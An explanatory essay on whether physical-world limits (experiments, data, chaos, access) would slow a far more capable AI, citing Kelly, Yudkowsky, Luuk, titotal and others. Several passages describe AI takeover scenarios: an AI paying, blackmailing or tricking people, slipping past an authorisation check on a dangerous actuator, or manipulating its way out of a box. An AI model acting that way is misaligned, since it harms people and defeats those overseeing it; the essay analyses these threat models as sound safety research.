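# Whether advanced AI would be limited by its need to act in the physical world

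## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in wide use are computer programs running on chips in data centres. They receive signals as text, images, sound or instrument readings, and send signals out. They learn about the physical world only from data that people or machines have collected, and they can change it only through people or machines. For about twenty years, researchers and writers have disagreed over how far this dependence would hold back an AI much more capable than people. Some think such a system would find a way round it within days or weeks. Others think that materials, slow experiments and human institutions would determine how fast it could act, however clever it was.

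The disagreement matters for hopes about AI, such as how soon it might cure cancer, and for fears. The most serious fear is a *takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will, whether or not people survive.

### From signals to the physical world

A program in a data centre can observe or affect the physical world by several routes, which differ widely in speed and cost. The cheapest is stored data, such as scientific papers, genome databases and satellite archives, which hold observations already made. Networked devices can both observe and act, as when a camera sends pictures or a valve opens on command. An *actuator* is any part that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a small motor, a valve or a robot arm. Laboratories take orders online and send back results or materials, and in a *self-driving laboratory* software chooses the experiments and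 machines carry them out. A *human intermediary* is a person who observes or acts in the physical world at an AI system's request, knowingly or not. Software can also control robots remotely, which gives it something closer to a body.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, includes most of these routes in the definition of "powerful AI" that he uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The system he describes has no body, but it has every interface that a person working remotely has, including video, a keyboard and internet access. It can order materials, direct experiments, give instructions to people and operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. It works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Most of the dispute is about how much these response times would limit such a system.

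### Intelligence, knowledge and access

If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, as Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. That definition also settles the question about physical limits by definition, since a system that fails because it has no hands counts as less intelligent.

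In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, offers a narrower set of terms. *Intelligence* is how well a system picks good hypotheses and plans from the knowledge it has. *Knowledge* is the task-relevant facts and know-how it can use without new observation. *Access* is the set of actions it can carry out, given its tools, permissions and physical connections. Luuk and some other authors call this "control". To compare the intelligence of two systems, Luuk gives both the same knowledge and computing budget and asks each for a ranked list of hypotheses. A fixed test procedure accepts or rejects each hypothesis. The more intelligent system is the one whose lists score higher on average, with higher-ranked entries counting at least as much as lower-ranked ones.

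A document that the system is already allowed to open counts as knowledge. Breaking into a private database counts as a gain in access, which then adds to the system's knowledge, and running an instrument counts as an experiment. These distinctions matter because stories about a sudden AI takeover often attribute to intelligence alone what the AI gained through break-ins or experiments.

An attempt to solve a problem can fail for lack of intelligence, knowledge or access. Suppose a heating engineer is helping a stranger fix a cold boiler by telephone. A dull engineer lacks the intelligence to find the fault and will have the caller replace the wrong parts, even with the manual open and a caller ready to turn any valve. A brilliant engineer can narrow down the possible faults, but lacks the knowledge to identify the actual one until someone goes down to the cellar and reads the pressure gauge.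 An engineer who knows exactly which valve to turn still lacks access if the caller has no spanner, distrusts a voice on the telephone, or has hung up.

Physical tests also take time. Reading the gauge takes a minute, but finding out whether the repair holds means running the boiler overnight, however quickly anyone on the line thinks. An *experimental bottleneck* is the limit that the time and equipment needed for physical tests set on progress. The stranger may also overtighten the joint, because judging how tight to make it takes *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that nobody has written down and that people normally learn by doing.

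In Luuk's scheme knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve, and access limits what knowledge can achieve. He makes two exceptions. An agent with decisive access can do a great deal of damage while understanding very little, and a good enough recipe can stand in for cleverness. (He also turns the scheme into a simulation of how much faster a smarter searcher makes discoveries.)

A well-known sceptical argument concerns a case where only access is missing. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour as well as anyone alive, but that would not get it into the carrier. Cegłowski thought an AI on a server would be in the same position and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. That last point weakens the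 example, because Hawking could have asked someone else in the house to pick up the cat.

The outcome then depends on whether the other person agrees, which is mostly what Patel's essay is about. He argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from outthinking them. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Access in this sense depends partly on other people, and an AI would not automatically gain it by having a better model of the world.

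Economists ask which input is scarce. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. An earlier Amodei essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), applies this example to "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. The answer will differ between proving a theorem and testing a vaccine, so no single figure could express how far AI depends on the physical world.

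### Four claims that need separating

People who say that AI "can't do anything without a body" may mean any of four things.

AI systems already get things done through networks, hired people and robots. This counts against the boldest claim about AI's physical limits, which is that an AI could not affect the world at all.

A more careful sceptic accepts that an AI could have this influence but says it could not learn fast enough. New drugs and new physics depend on facts that nobody has yet observed, and the experimental bottleneck determines how soon they can be observed. The relevant evidence is what software has inferred from existing data, how much choosing experiments well reduces the number needed, and how fast automated laboratories run.

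An AI might also be limited by how fast it could build. Even with a finished design for a better robot, the mining, machining and assembly would remain to be done. The main measure of this speed is the *doubling time*, which is how long a stock of machines takes to produce as many again. It depends on the state of robot hardware, the growth rates of factories, and the prospects for microscopic self-copying machines that might not need factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the AI journalist Timothy B. Lee says he expects it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities to a hundred million or a billion affordable ones.

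The last claim is that an AI could not do without people. The opposite is *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves if all people were gone. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. One of Lee's reasons is that industry depends on tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that know-how by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

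One of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI that needs people to run its power stations could still rule them. In an earlier essay on self-sufficiency, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control "while still depending on humans for key physical tasks". They could not kill everyone without destroying themselves too. Slow learning may not protect people either. One of Luuk's routes to catastrophe involves an actuator that can already do enormous harm and is protected by a narrow authorisation check. An AI that got past the check could do that harm without discovering or building anything more.

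### What agents on the market can already reach

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. They are now consumer products, and some make phone calls. Meta's agent Muse calls American businesses to book tables or follow up with insurers. According to Under30CEO's *AI Phone Calls Go Mainstream as Meta Muse Dials Businesses* (2026), Meta opened the feature to every paying US subscriber on 12 November 2026, a month after announcing that Muse had passed 10 million users.

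The trials before that launch show how such access can fail. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam cites a Reuters report that one insurance company kept hanging up once its staff recognised the caller as an AI. Meta then gave half its employees a version that could pass a request to a human contractor. The contractors completed 95 to 98% of their calls, and the AI working alone completed fewer. The insurer's staff refused to deal with an AI, and nothing in the case suggests that Muse reasoned badly.

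Money is similar. On the iLands platform, agents must pay for their own computing. *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"* (2026), from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the company counted more than 89,000 agents in early October 2026, and that 173 had gone dormant by September after their funds ran out. One agent emailed a local newspaper on Long Island and offered a 700-word article for $75. At the end of September, its log showed five days of resources left and no income. Evidently, an agent that can receive money is not necessarily good at earning it, though this is weak evidence about more capable systems.

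People can also withdraw access they have granted. The Romanian outlet HotNews reports in *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos* that Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have begun to restrict AI agents' access to customer accounts after noticing activity they considered suspicious. In some cases, customers had handed over their login details.

With products like these on sale, an AI that can reach nothing outside its own computer is mainly a thought experiment. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) describes one kept in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. Such an AI would be "possibly safe but definitely useless". If its keepers ask for a cancer cure and inject the resulting drug into millions of patients, the AI has acted on the outside world. The keepers could test the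 drug first, but they would still be accepting some risk in exchange for a benefit, as people do with every deployed system.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It argues that an AI could likewise act through people by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking them. The comparison shows that a person can direct physical events without being present. It is less helpful in explaining how an AI would get started, because a crime boss usually has an organisation before the arrest, with members who know the consequences of disobeying.

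### Thinkism and its critics

The remaining issue is speed, where the sceptical position got its name from *Thinkism*, a 2008 post by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, on his blog, The Technium. Kelly was answering a story in which a new superhuman AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power, solves the design of artificial proteins within hours, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly accepted that smarter-than-human AI might well arrive by 2045, but said that "not much" would happen the next day.

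Kelly attributes thinkism, the belief that enough thinking will solve problems, to "a confusion between intelligence and work". He argues that the published literature does not contain the facts needed to explain how a cell ages, so experiments have to produce them. Those experiments take time because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Physics also depends on equipment, and without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Simulations don't remove the delay, because someone has to check them against the real process, at the speed that process runs.

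When Kelly restated the argument in 2017, he added that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only if it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. He acknowledged that simplified models are still useful for ruling out poor ideas.

The argument is strong against a transformation overnight but much weaker against one in five years. Kelly himself expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, and he put the duration of biological experiments at "years, or months, or at least days". Nearly all of the dispute is about timescales within that range. If a project needs twenty slow steps in a row, the delay is months if each step takes days, and decades if each takes years.

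Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued the opposite a year before Kelly's post, in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. He describes early humans as an outsider might have seen them, as soft animals without claws or armour, with fingers too weak to break a tree. Nothing about them suggested that they would make steel, let alone edit DNA. They did both by thinking, and invented money along the way, so Yudkowsky sees no reason an AI would need a programmer to build it a robot body before it could do anything interesting over the internet.

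This argument is a persuasive reply to the claim that a bodiless AI could do nothing. Intelligence can increase access to the physical world, and an AI would begin with a whole industrial civilisation to work through, where the first humans had sticks and stones. But the argument is poor evidence about speed, because humans had hands and still needed a very long time and countless failed attempts to get from the first tools to the first steel. Yudkowsky's essay also lists feats that people find hard to believe one power could achieve, including a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and cures for cancer and ageing. A proof needs no laboratory, but a cure has to work in living patients, and someone has to check that it does.

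Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He concedes that science needs experiments and says the disagreement comes down to two questions: how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to.

Anissimov is optimistic about the speed of experiments. He suggests that researchers could run each one faster, learn more from it, run many at once, or choose better ones. He cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. This answers only part of Kelly's objection, because extra machines save no time when the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last. Anissimov also supposes that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand,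 though he admits that this may or may not be so.

His historical evidence consists of conclusions that people could have reached but did not. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Polished lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the seventeenth century. So known facts can support far more conclusions than anyone has drawn from them. It is harder to say how many remain undrawn now that millions of trained scientists are looking, and ancient examples cannot settle that question.

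Anissimov's other example is a portrait of Napoleon reduced to a grid of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information, which half the people in one study recognised. He takes it to show how little data a well-adapted mind requires. But the viewers had seen Napoleon before, so they only needed enough information to pick his face out of the many they remembered. Someone who had never seen a picture of him could not have recognised him from the pixels, however long they looked.

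## What can be worked out from existing data

The Napoleon portrait leaves open how much a reasoner could learn from a little data about something it had never seen. Yudkowsky gave the best-known optimistic answer in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256, timed to line up only for telescopes on Earth. Read as ones and zeros, the changes add up to about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half, and then they stop. The pattern is too repetitive to be a compressed message, and physicists come to suspect it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A rival theory is that it encodes a simple computer program. Ten years later a second picture begins, and its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the rival theory. After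 the third picture, people have to make a big correction to the physics they have inferred. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that scientists, including Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information in their observations. He writes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading hypothesis.

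The benchmark is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. A hypothesis that takes *k* bits to write down starts at roughly 2^−k, so it needs about *k* bits of evidence in its favour to reach even odds. The basic laws of physics are short, and a webcam frame can hold millions of bits. Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what can be inferred, because one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he thinks the limit is far above anything scientists have achieved.

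How much we can learn from data depends on more than the number of bits, because data help to choose between two theories only where the theories predict different data. If both predict the same pixels, recording more frames doesn't change their relative odds.

### Many laws fit a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal based a rebuttal on this point. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a surprising amount from the first few frames of a falling apple, including the existence of solid objects, three dimensions and acceleration. But later frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

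Even Newton's law of gravity, under which all masses attract each other, could not be worked out from watching two apples fall side by side. The apples move in the same direction at the same rate, and not visibly towards each other, which looks like evidence against the law. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction alone would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an error that does not affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a force in the laboratory.

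Other explanations fit the video just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an off-screen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a preference for simple theories counts against it. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The evidence for Einstein's theory included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and a slight bending of starlight that astronomers photographed during a solar eclipse. titotal also admits that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory.

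Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. They said that general relativity and Newton's law predict almost exactly the same motion for a falling apple, so the frames give no reason to prefer either theory, and what matters is which is simpler to state from scratch. One commenter thought it might well be Einstein's. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to compute. The commenter answered that a theory can be simple to state but very hard to calculate with, which is true of several theories that physicists consider elegant.

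The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. As worded, Yudkowsky's claim is only that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, which is plausible, since mathematicians had invented the geometry it uses before Einstein needed it. titotal asks whether the system could know that this law, out of all those it had thought of, was the true one. titotal's rebuttal is right on that question, which matters because a system that has to act on its conclusions needs a way to choose among the candidates.

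### From general laws to particular facts

titotal does not expect any real AI to be so starved of data. A system that can read the internet can look up general relativity on Wikipedia, along with every other law of physics that matters in daily life. Yudkowsky's story takes the same turn. Its humans eventually get access to the aliens' internet, read a handful of their physics papers, and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had.

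The dispute is therefore about the consequences of the laws, which are hard to work out partly because of the computation required. The Schrödinger equation describes the electrons in any molecule or crystal, but each electron's behaviour depends on all the others. On a grid with ten points in each direction, a direct description of *N* electrons takes 10^(3N) numbers. For a single unit of table salt, which has 28 electrons, that is 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists and chemists therefore use approximations, which are often very good, but their errors vary from one material to the next and have to be checked against measurements. A better reasoner would probably find better approximations, though nobody knows how much better they can get.

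Other facts can't be worked out from the laws of physics, even with unlimited computing power. Those laws allow countless kinds of liver cell, and evolution happened to produce the ones that people have. They also allow any number of mutations in a given patient's tumour. Reasoning can recover these details only if someone has observed them or something correlated with them. A clever reasoner might still find answers in existing records that nobody has yet extracted.

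Protein structure turned out to be predictable from existing data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape required X-ray crystallography or a similar method, which could take months or years for one protein. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a blind test whose organisers hold back newly measured structures until the predictions are in. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

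AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from data rather than deriving them from the laws of physics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It also used the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two positions in a chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the chain is folded. Accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about thirty known relatives.

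Both camps can cite this result. The program predicted more than a thousand structures for every one that laboratories had measured, so the existing data contained far more information than biologists had known how to use. But those measurements took half a century, and the program could not have been trained without them. The success may also be hard to repeat, because few parts of biology have an archive so large, uniform and closely tied to the question people wanted to answer. Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to predict what will happen in a patient who takes a drug that binds to it.

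### Telling cause from effect

Data can also be plentiful and relevant and still not settle what causes what. Suppose a hospital measures the level of some protein in 100 people. Fifty have a raised level, and 40 of those have a certain disease. Of the 50 with a normal level, 10 have the disease. The protein may be causing the disease, or the disease may be raising the protein. The figures fit both accounts equally well, because

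P(protein) × P(disease | protein) = P(disease) × P(protein | disease)

where the vertical bar means "given". A million more patients would make the percentages more exact without favouring either account.

The two accounts predict different results if someone changes the protein level. Suppose another 100 people take a drug that keeps the protein at its normal level. If the protein causes the disease, about 20 of them should fall ill instead of 50. If the disease raises the protein, or a third factor causes both, the number should stay at 50. A company deciding whether to develop the drug needs to know whether the protein causes the disease, and an AI could not work that out from the original table, however intelligent it was.

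With three or more quantities, passive observation can sometimes reveal more about what causes what. If A and C independently affect B, then A and C are unrelated in general but related among cases with the same value of B. If instead A affects B and B affects C, then A and C are related in general but unrelated among cases with the same value of B. The scientists in *That Alien Message* look for such patterns in the flickering stars. But the second pattern also appears when C affects B and B affects A, or when B affects both A and C. Statisticians call these three structures Markov equivalent.

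Some ways around the problem need no new experiment. Existing records may show which of two events came first. Interventions also sometimes occur naturally. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so if a variant raises the level of a protein from birth, researchers can learn what a raised level does by studying its carriers. The scientific literature also describes an enormous number of interventions that people made for other reasons. An AI system that had absorbed all of it would need new experiments less often than a team that had read a fraction. Existing data would still not be enough where neither people nor natural accidents had ever changed the thing in question, which is normally the case with a truly new drug.

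### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Even a reasoner that knew every law and every cause would have trouble with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors double in a time *d*, an initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2^(t/d) after a time *t*. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, so

forecast horizon = *d* × log₂(tolerable error / initial error).

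A forecast's horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better measurement extends it very little. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments ten times more precise then extend the horizon by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Each further 6.6 days requires another tenfold improvement, so a millionfold improvement adds about 40 days. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because very small errors double faster than large ones.

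Heninger (2023), of AI Impacts, worked out a simple case using pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps *L* of 5 centimetres. If two paths differ slightly when they reach a disk, they strike its curved surface at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the next disk, the distance between the paths has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

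Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball beyond twelve bounces, because quantum mechanics rules out locating it more precisely than an atom's width. That limit is too strict, since the uncertainty principle allows much finer precision for an object as heavy as a steel ball. But the exact limit hardly matters, because locating the ball a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

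In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. The argument works best against AI takeover stories that depend on exact predictions through one chaotic system after another, because more intelligence would not make those predictions possible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes such a story. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with the AI's factories being built.

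AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) extends the argument to manipulation. Chaotic activity in networks of neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. An AI therefore could not reliably find the right words to manipulate someone by trying thousands of them on a simulation of that person. This is only slightly reassuring, because ordinary persuasion doesn't need such a simulation. Advertisers and confidence tricksters rely on regularities in how people behave, and AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance.

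### Steering instead of predicting

Skilled pinball players still get high scores. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces around. This prevents long runs of bounces, so they don't need to predict the thirteenth bounce.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a short reply to the chaos argument, generalises from cases like this. It argues that if unpredictable systems made effective planning impossible, humans could not plan either. People have found many regularities to exploit in a partly chaotic world, and nobody has shown that they have found nearly all of them. The reply adds that control can remove chaos. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably if left alone, but rapid vibration will hold it upright.

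Steering works because it corrects errors while they are still small. If errors double every two days and a controller corrects them once a day, they grow by a factor of only about 1.4 between corrections. AI Impacts similarly argues that people can partly influence the weather by seeding clouds, provided that they adjust their actions every day.

Steering is a good answer to the claim that chaos caps what a superintelligence could achieve. But it requires less knowledge only by requiring more access to the world, which matters a great deal for a system without a body. A controller needs sensors that keep supplying data and actuators strong and fast enough to make the corrections. Chaos would fully limit an AI that could send one message and then had to wait. It would limit an AI in daily contact with thousands of people and machines much less, though each correction would also give someone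 a chance to notice or refuse.

### What AI got from existing weather data

Hurricane forecasting shows what better inference can achieve in a chaotic system. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicts a storm's track, strength and size. Older models mostly calculate the motion of the air from physical equations, while this one applies patterns learned from past weather to the current state of the atmosphere. It was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and nearly 5,000 historical storms, according to *WeatherNext* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

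On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. This improvement did not require a new network of satellites. The model works on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, much coarser than forecasters had thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength. Google DeepMind says that researchers do not yet fully understand why this is enough. A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

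Results from live hurricane seasons support this. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) reported a preliminary count for 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model. In 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. When Hurricane Isaias approached the US coast that October, conventional models at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore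 there, near Destin, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

These results are consistent with the formula for the forecast horizon. Forecasts go wrong because the starting measurements are inexact and because the model handles them imperfectly, and the AI seems to have reduced the second kind of error. If errors double every two days, extending the forecast by a day is equivalent to cutting the initial error by about 30%. One of the paper's referees thought the model was unlikely to have reached the limit of what is predictable, so forecasts may improve further. The same referee complained that the first draft contained little evidence for forecasts beyond five days, despite the claim of up to 15.

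The model also depends heavily on earlier observation and theory. Its training data included ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old measurements with a physics-based model. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center notes in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models built the baseline from which the AI learned. Storm records are better for the North Atlantic than for some other oceans, and the referee asked whether what the model learned from the Atlantic might cause errors in its Indian Ocean forecasts. Each new forecast also needs fresh observations of the atmosphere, because training on past storms gives the model no information about the current one.

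Forecasts for a whole season are still much less accurate. In April 2026 Colorado State University predicted that the total energy of the year's Atlantic storms would be 73% of the average, and by August it had cut that to 41%. The season ended at 16%, with a single hurricane, according to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026). The university's forecasters had expected a quiet season but underestimated how strongly that year's El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would suppress Atlantic storms. Their outlook is separate from DeepMind's storm forecasts, so its error isn't evidence of how well an AI would do months ahead.

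## How far better reasoning reduces the need for experiments

When existing data cannot settle a question, somebody has to run an experiment and wait for the result. Faster thought shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same problem in computers, where speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. The resulting formula is known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, then

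speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes ten years, with three years of thinking and seven of waiting for tests. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the three years shrink to less than four months and the project takes 7.3 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the seven years of waiting, so faster thinking alone can't speed up the project more than about 1.4 times.

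Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around most physical limits, but they accept this arithmetic. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse makes the whole trip only 2.5 times faster, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

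Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories, a fast thinker could direct a thousand seven-year projects in parallel. Output would increase enormously, though each project would still take seven years.

The formula also assumes that the tests stay the same. Some of those seven years were probably spent on experiments that a better scientist would not have run.

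### Choosing better experiments

Luuk offers a simple model of how much better choices help. A searcher faces a pool of untested hypotheses, of which a share *r* are productive, meaning that testing one would bring a real advance. The searcher's skill, *b*, is the probability of spotting the best productive hypothesis and testing it next. The rest of the time the searcher picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*. So

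chance that the next test is productive = *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. Each test then has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 chance of success for a searcher with a skill of 0.9, and a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 chance for one with a skill of 0.1. The better searcher needs about 4.8 times fewer tests, which cuts seven years of waiting to about a year and a half.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Tests per success at *b* = 0.9 | Tests per success at *b* = 0.1 | Ratio |
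|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The better searcher needs about one test per success in every row. The ratio rises only because the weaker searcher wastes more tests as productive hypotheses get rarer. As *r* approaches zero, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Luuk also ran a simulation with 100 real hypotheses, some of which the searcher can test only after confirming others. Most scenarios add duds, up to nine for every real hypothesis. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times at each of five skill levels.

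Raising the skill from 0.1 to 0.9 made the search 1.8 times faster in the easiest scenario, where the searcher already knew most of the answers and there were no duds. In the physical scenario, where the searcher started with little knowledge and many duds, it was 8.9 times faster, just under the ceiling of 9. Adding duds to the easiest scenario raised the weaker searcher's time from 22 units to 98, but the better searcher's time only from 12 to 13.

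Even a perfect selector needed 902 units of time in the physical scenario, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. A typical run required only about nine successful tests, but they had to happen one after another. If each test took a week, they would take about two months, and if each took a year, about nine years. The weaker searcher finished the digital scenario in 90 units, about a tenth of the time the perfect selector needed in the physical one.

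Compulsory delays had a similar effect. In another digital scenario, testing ten of the most important hypotheses required outside approval, which made each of those tests take 20 times as long. The better searcher's advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8. This is another example of Amdahl's law, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a fast searcher's time.

Luuk concludes that stories in which an AI quickly completes physical research assume both that intelligence gives a large advantage and that hypotheses can be tested quickly, which are rarely true together. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most of the plausible hypotheses are wrong, and in the physical world, finding out which ones are wrong usually requires slow tests.

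### How much depends on the model's assumptions

The ceiling of 9 depends entirely on the two skill values. If the weaker searcher has a skill of 0.009, the ceiling rises to 100, and in the physical simulation the better searcher was 55 times faster. Nobody has measured *b* for human scientists, so the model cannot predict how much faster an AI would be.

How much skill at choosing tests helps also depends on the problem. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible settings. If a wrong setting gives no clue, even a genius needs about 5,000 tries on average. But if each wheel clicks softly when it reaches the right digit, someone who notices can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 40 tries.

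The model leaves out this second kind of cleverness, because each test in it accepts or rejects a single hypothesis. Luuk replies that more informative tests would add little, since the perfect selector already runs almost the minimum number of tests. This reply holds only if every advance needs its own test. By contrast, the lock-picker rules out a thousand settings at once each time it turns a wheel and hears nothing. But some locks don't click, and even a highly intelligent lock-picker would have to try their settings one at a time.

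The model also assumes that a test always takes the same time, however clever the searcher is. Luuk calls this the model's strongest structural commitment and admits that it leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster. He adds that any new method must itself be tested before people can rely on it.

The importance of that objection depends on the length of the project. Suppose the seven years of waiting consist of fourteen consecutive six-month tests, and a new method takes a year to develop but cuts each test to one month. The project then takes 26 months, including development, instead of 84. But if better choices have already reduced the fourteen tests to three, the new method saves only three months, cutting the total from 18 months to 15. The savings from better choices and faster methods therefore partly overlap, unless the development time can be spread across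 many projects.

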